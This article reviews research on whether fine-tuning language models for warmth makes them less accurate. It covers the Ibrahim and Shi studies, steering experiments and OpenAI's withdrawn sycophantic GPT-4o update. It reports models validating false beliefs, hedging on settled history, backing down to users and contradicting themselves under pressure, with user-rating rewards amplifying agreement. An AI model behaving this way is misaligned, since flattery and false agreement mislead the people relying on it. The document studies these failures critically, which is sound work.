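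Finally, the researchers used a system prompt to tell three models to be warm, without retraining them. Accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than it had with retraining. Qwen's error rate rose 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Llama 70B's error rate fell 4.4 points on plain questions and stayed about the same when the user stated a wrong belief.

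### Friendly words or softened corrections

The cold control differs from the warm style in more than friendliness. The instructions for the warm rewrites also asked GPT-4o to reassure people, validate their feelings and offer "gentle comfort, especially with challenging or complicated information". The instructions for the cold rewrites removed reassurance and validation along with the friendly wording. The experiment therefore can't show whether the damage came from the friendly wording or from reassuring people.

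Suppose a user writes, "I think antibiotics will cure my cold." Both invented replies below are warm:

- "I wish they would! Sadly, colds come from viruses, and antibiotics don't touch those. I hope you feel better soon."
- "It makes complete sense to want something that works, and lots of people feel better after antibiotics."

Only the first reply keeps the correction. A model trained on thousands of replies that validate the user could learn to write replies like the second even if no training example contained a factual error.

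The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* gives example answers from original models and from versions trained to sound warm. Asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina, an original model replied that he killed himself in Berlin on 30 April 1945. The warm version began, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together", reported that many people believe in the escape, and added that there was "no definitive proof". That careful-sounding hedge treats a false story as an open question. In another case, warm Mistral apologised for an earlier "mix-up" and thanked the user for a correction, although each test question was a single message. It seems to have learned to back down as well as to sound warm.

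One answer to this criticism is that people count reassurance as part of warmth, so a company that trains for warmth will usually get both. That is a fair warning to companies, but a developer who wants a friendly and accurate model needs to know which part of warmth to leave out.

Ibrahim and colleagues state their conclusion more firmly in some places than in others. In their introduction, they write that warmth training itself "is what accounts for" the loss of accuracy, but when discussing the cold models they conclude that changes related to warmth "probably drive" it. The university's press release reads "Warmth itself is the cause". The results support the narrower claim that fine-tuning on this kind of warm rewrite made these five models less accurate.

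Researchers could separate the two explanations by training copies of a model on four versions of the same conversations, with friendly or neutral wording and with or without added reassurance. If errors increased with the reassurance rather than the friendly wording, developers could keep the friendly wording with little loss of accuracy.

### A reply that blames the training data

Shi and colleagues added a control that Ibrahim and colleagues did not include, training on the original ShareGPT replies. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on either the original replies or warm rewrites. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

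| Model | TruthfulQA: untouched | TruthfulQA: warm | TriviaQA: untouched | TriviaQA: warm | MedQA: untouched | MedQA: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9 | −9 | −2 | −6 | −2 | −3 |
| Qwen3 8B | −9 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −3 | −4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | −3 | −2 | −14 | −5 | −10 | −9 |

Averaged over the nine comparisons, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on untouched replies and 5.9 points after training on warm ones. Shi and colleagues blame distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations differed too much from the test questions, and conclude that warmth is not the root cause.

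This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. Shi and colleagues trained on about ten times as many conversations, which could do enough general damage to hide an effect of tone, whereas the cold models in the original study showed little such damage. Shi's versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA were also multiple-choice, which leaves less room for softened corrections than free text.

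The reply also provides little evidence about sycophancy. Its test used questions of opinion, and the three models already sided with the user 94% to 96% of the time before any extra training, so warmth could hardly raise that rate. Shi and colleagues did not test the ShareGPT-trained models on sad messages or users' false beliefs about facts, the conditions that caused the most trouble in the original study.

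In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the three models on warm answers to 4,803 examples that resembled the test tasks. The models' accuracy on the same three tests rose or fell by no more than 3 points. But the models may not have become much warmer. Llama's empathy score on a counselling test rose by only 0.14 on a 5-point scale, compared with 0.81 after the warm ShareGPT training, and Qwen's fell.

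The warm models also became less honest on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Llama's score fell by 23 points, Qwen's by 9 and DeepSeek's by 13. Shi and colleagues trained other copies on answers whose tone suited the task, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. With that training, Llama's score fell by 8 points, Qwen's rose by 20 and DeepSeek's fell by 6. Training a model to be warm all the time may therefore make it less honest even when it keeps its factual knowledge.

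### Attempts to keep the warmth and lose the errors

The simplest approach is to tell a model when to be warm. In Shi's tests, telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply cut its TriviaQA score from 73.2% to 62.0%. A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional topics gave the best TriviaQA score of the eight prompts tested. Llama 8B's results were less predictable. With the always-warm prompt, its mathematics score rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, but its medical reasoning score halved.

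Shi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with reinforcement learning to be more empathetic. It became worse at recalling facts and less honest, though this result comes from a single training run.

Cheung and Yang rewrote the training conversations so that the users were blunter and more sceptical, and the replies were warm and calming without endorsing harmful requests. Models trained on these conversations resisted harmful requests better than models trained on ordinary warm rewrites, and still scored as warmer than the original models. However, Cheung and Yang measured warmth with the same friend-and-stranger comparison. They also tested only safety, so their results don't show whether the method prevents factual errors.

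Another method, steering, needs no retraining. It pushes a language model's activations along the direction for a trait while the model writes. Fein and colleagues, by contrast, removed the direction for hedging from reward models' activations. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried steering with warmth and sycophancy, mainly in Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. The scores below are the percentage of test questions on which the model favoured the warm or the sycophantic answer.

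| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| More warmth | 84.5 | 66.0 |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Both, ordinary method | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, directions separated | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Adding warmth did not increase sycophancy, but sycophancy was already so high that it had little room to rise. Reducing sycophancy removed much of the warmth. In the last row, the researchers changed the coordinates so that moving along one trait did not also mean moving along the other. This recovered part of the lost warmth, but the model was still much colder than at the start.

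*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports a cleaner separation between praise and false agreement in three other models. Steering could raise false agreement with the user without affecting praise or justified agreement, and could change praise separately. Ordinary training may still often produce praise and false agreement together.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together. They did not test either idea.

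All five models in the original study date from 2024, and most of the later experiments used small open models. Leading developers now have more elaborate training methods and much more capable models, so the size of the loss may be quite different for them. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that many makers of companion and counselling apps will keep using simple fine-tuning like the study's, and the results are more directly relevant to those products.

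### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o meant to make the default personality "more intuitive and effective". By 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was behaving badly and changed its system prompt as a quick fix. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

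OpenAI described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions".

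OpenAI also described the training in its second statement. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believed its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had "likely" amplified the shift.

OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but the company had no sycophancy test among its release checks and gave more weight to the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to add sycophancy tests.

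The incident is weak evidence that user ratings caused the sycophancy. The update combined several changes, including to memory and data freshness, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed. Withdrawing the update removed all of them at once, so the model's recovery doesn't show which ones mattered. To find out, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with the same update minus the user ratings and compare the two versions. OpenAI describes no such test in either statement.

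OpenAI's explanation is still plausible, because the company knew what had gone into the update and tests of open reward models have found a similar preference for agreeing with users. The incident is even weaker evidence about whether warmth makes a model inaccurate. Ibrahim and colleagues cite it as a sign that the trade-off they found already affects real products, but OpenAI's two statements describe flattery and agreement, and neither reports more factual errors.
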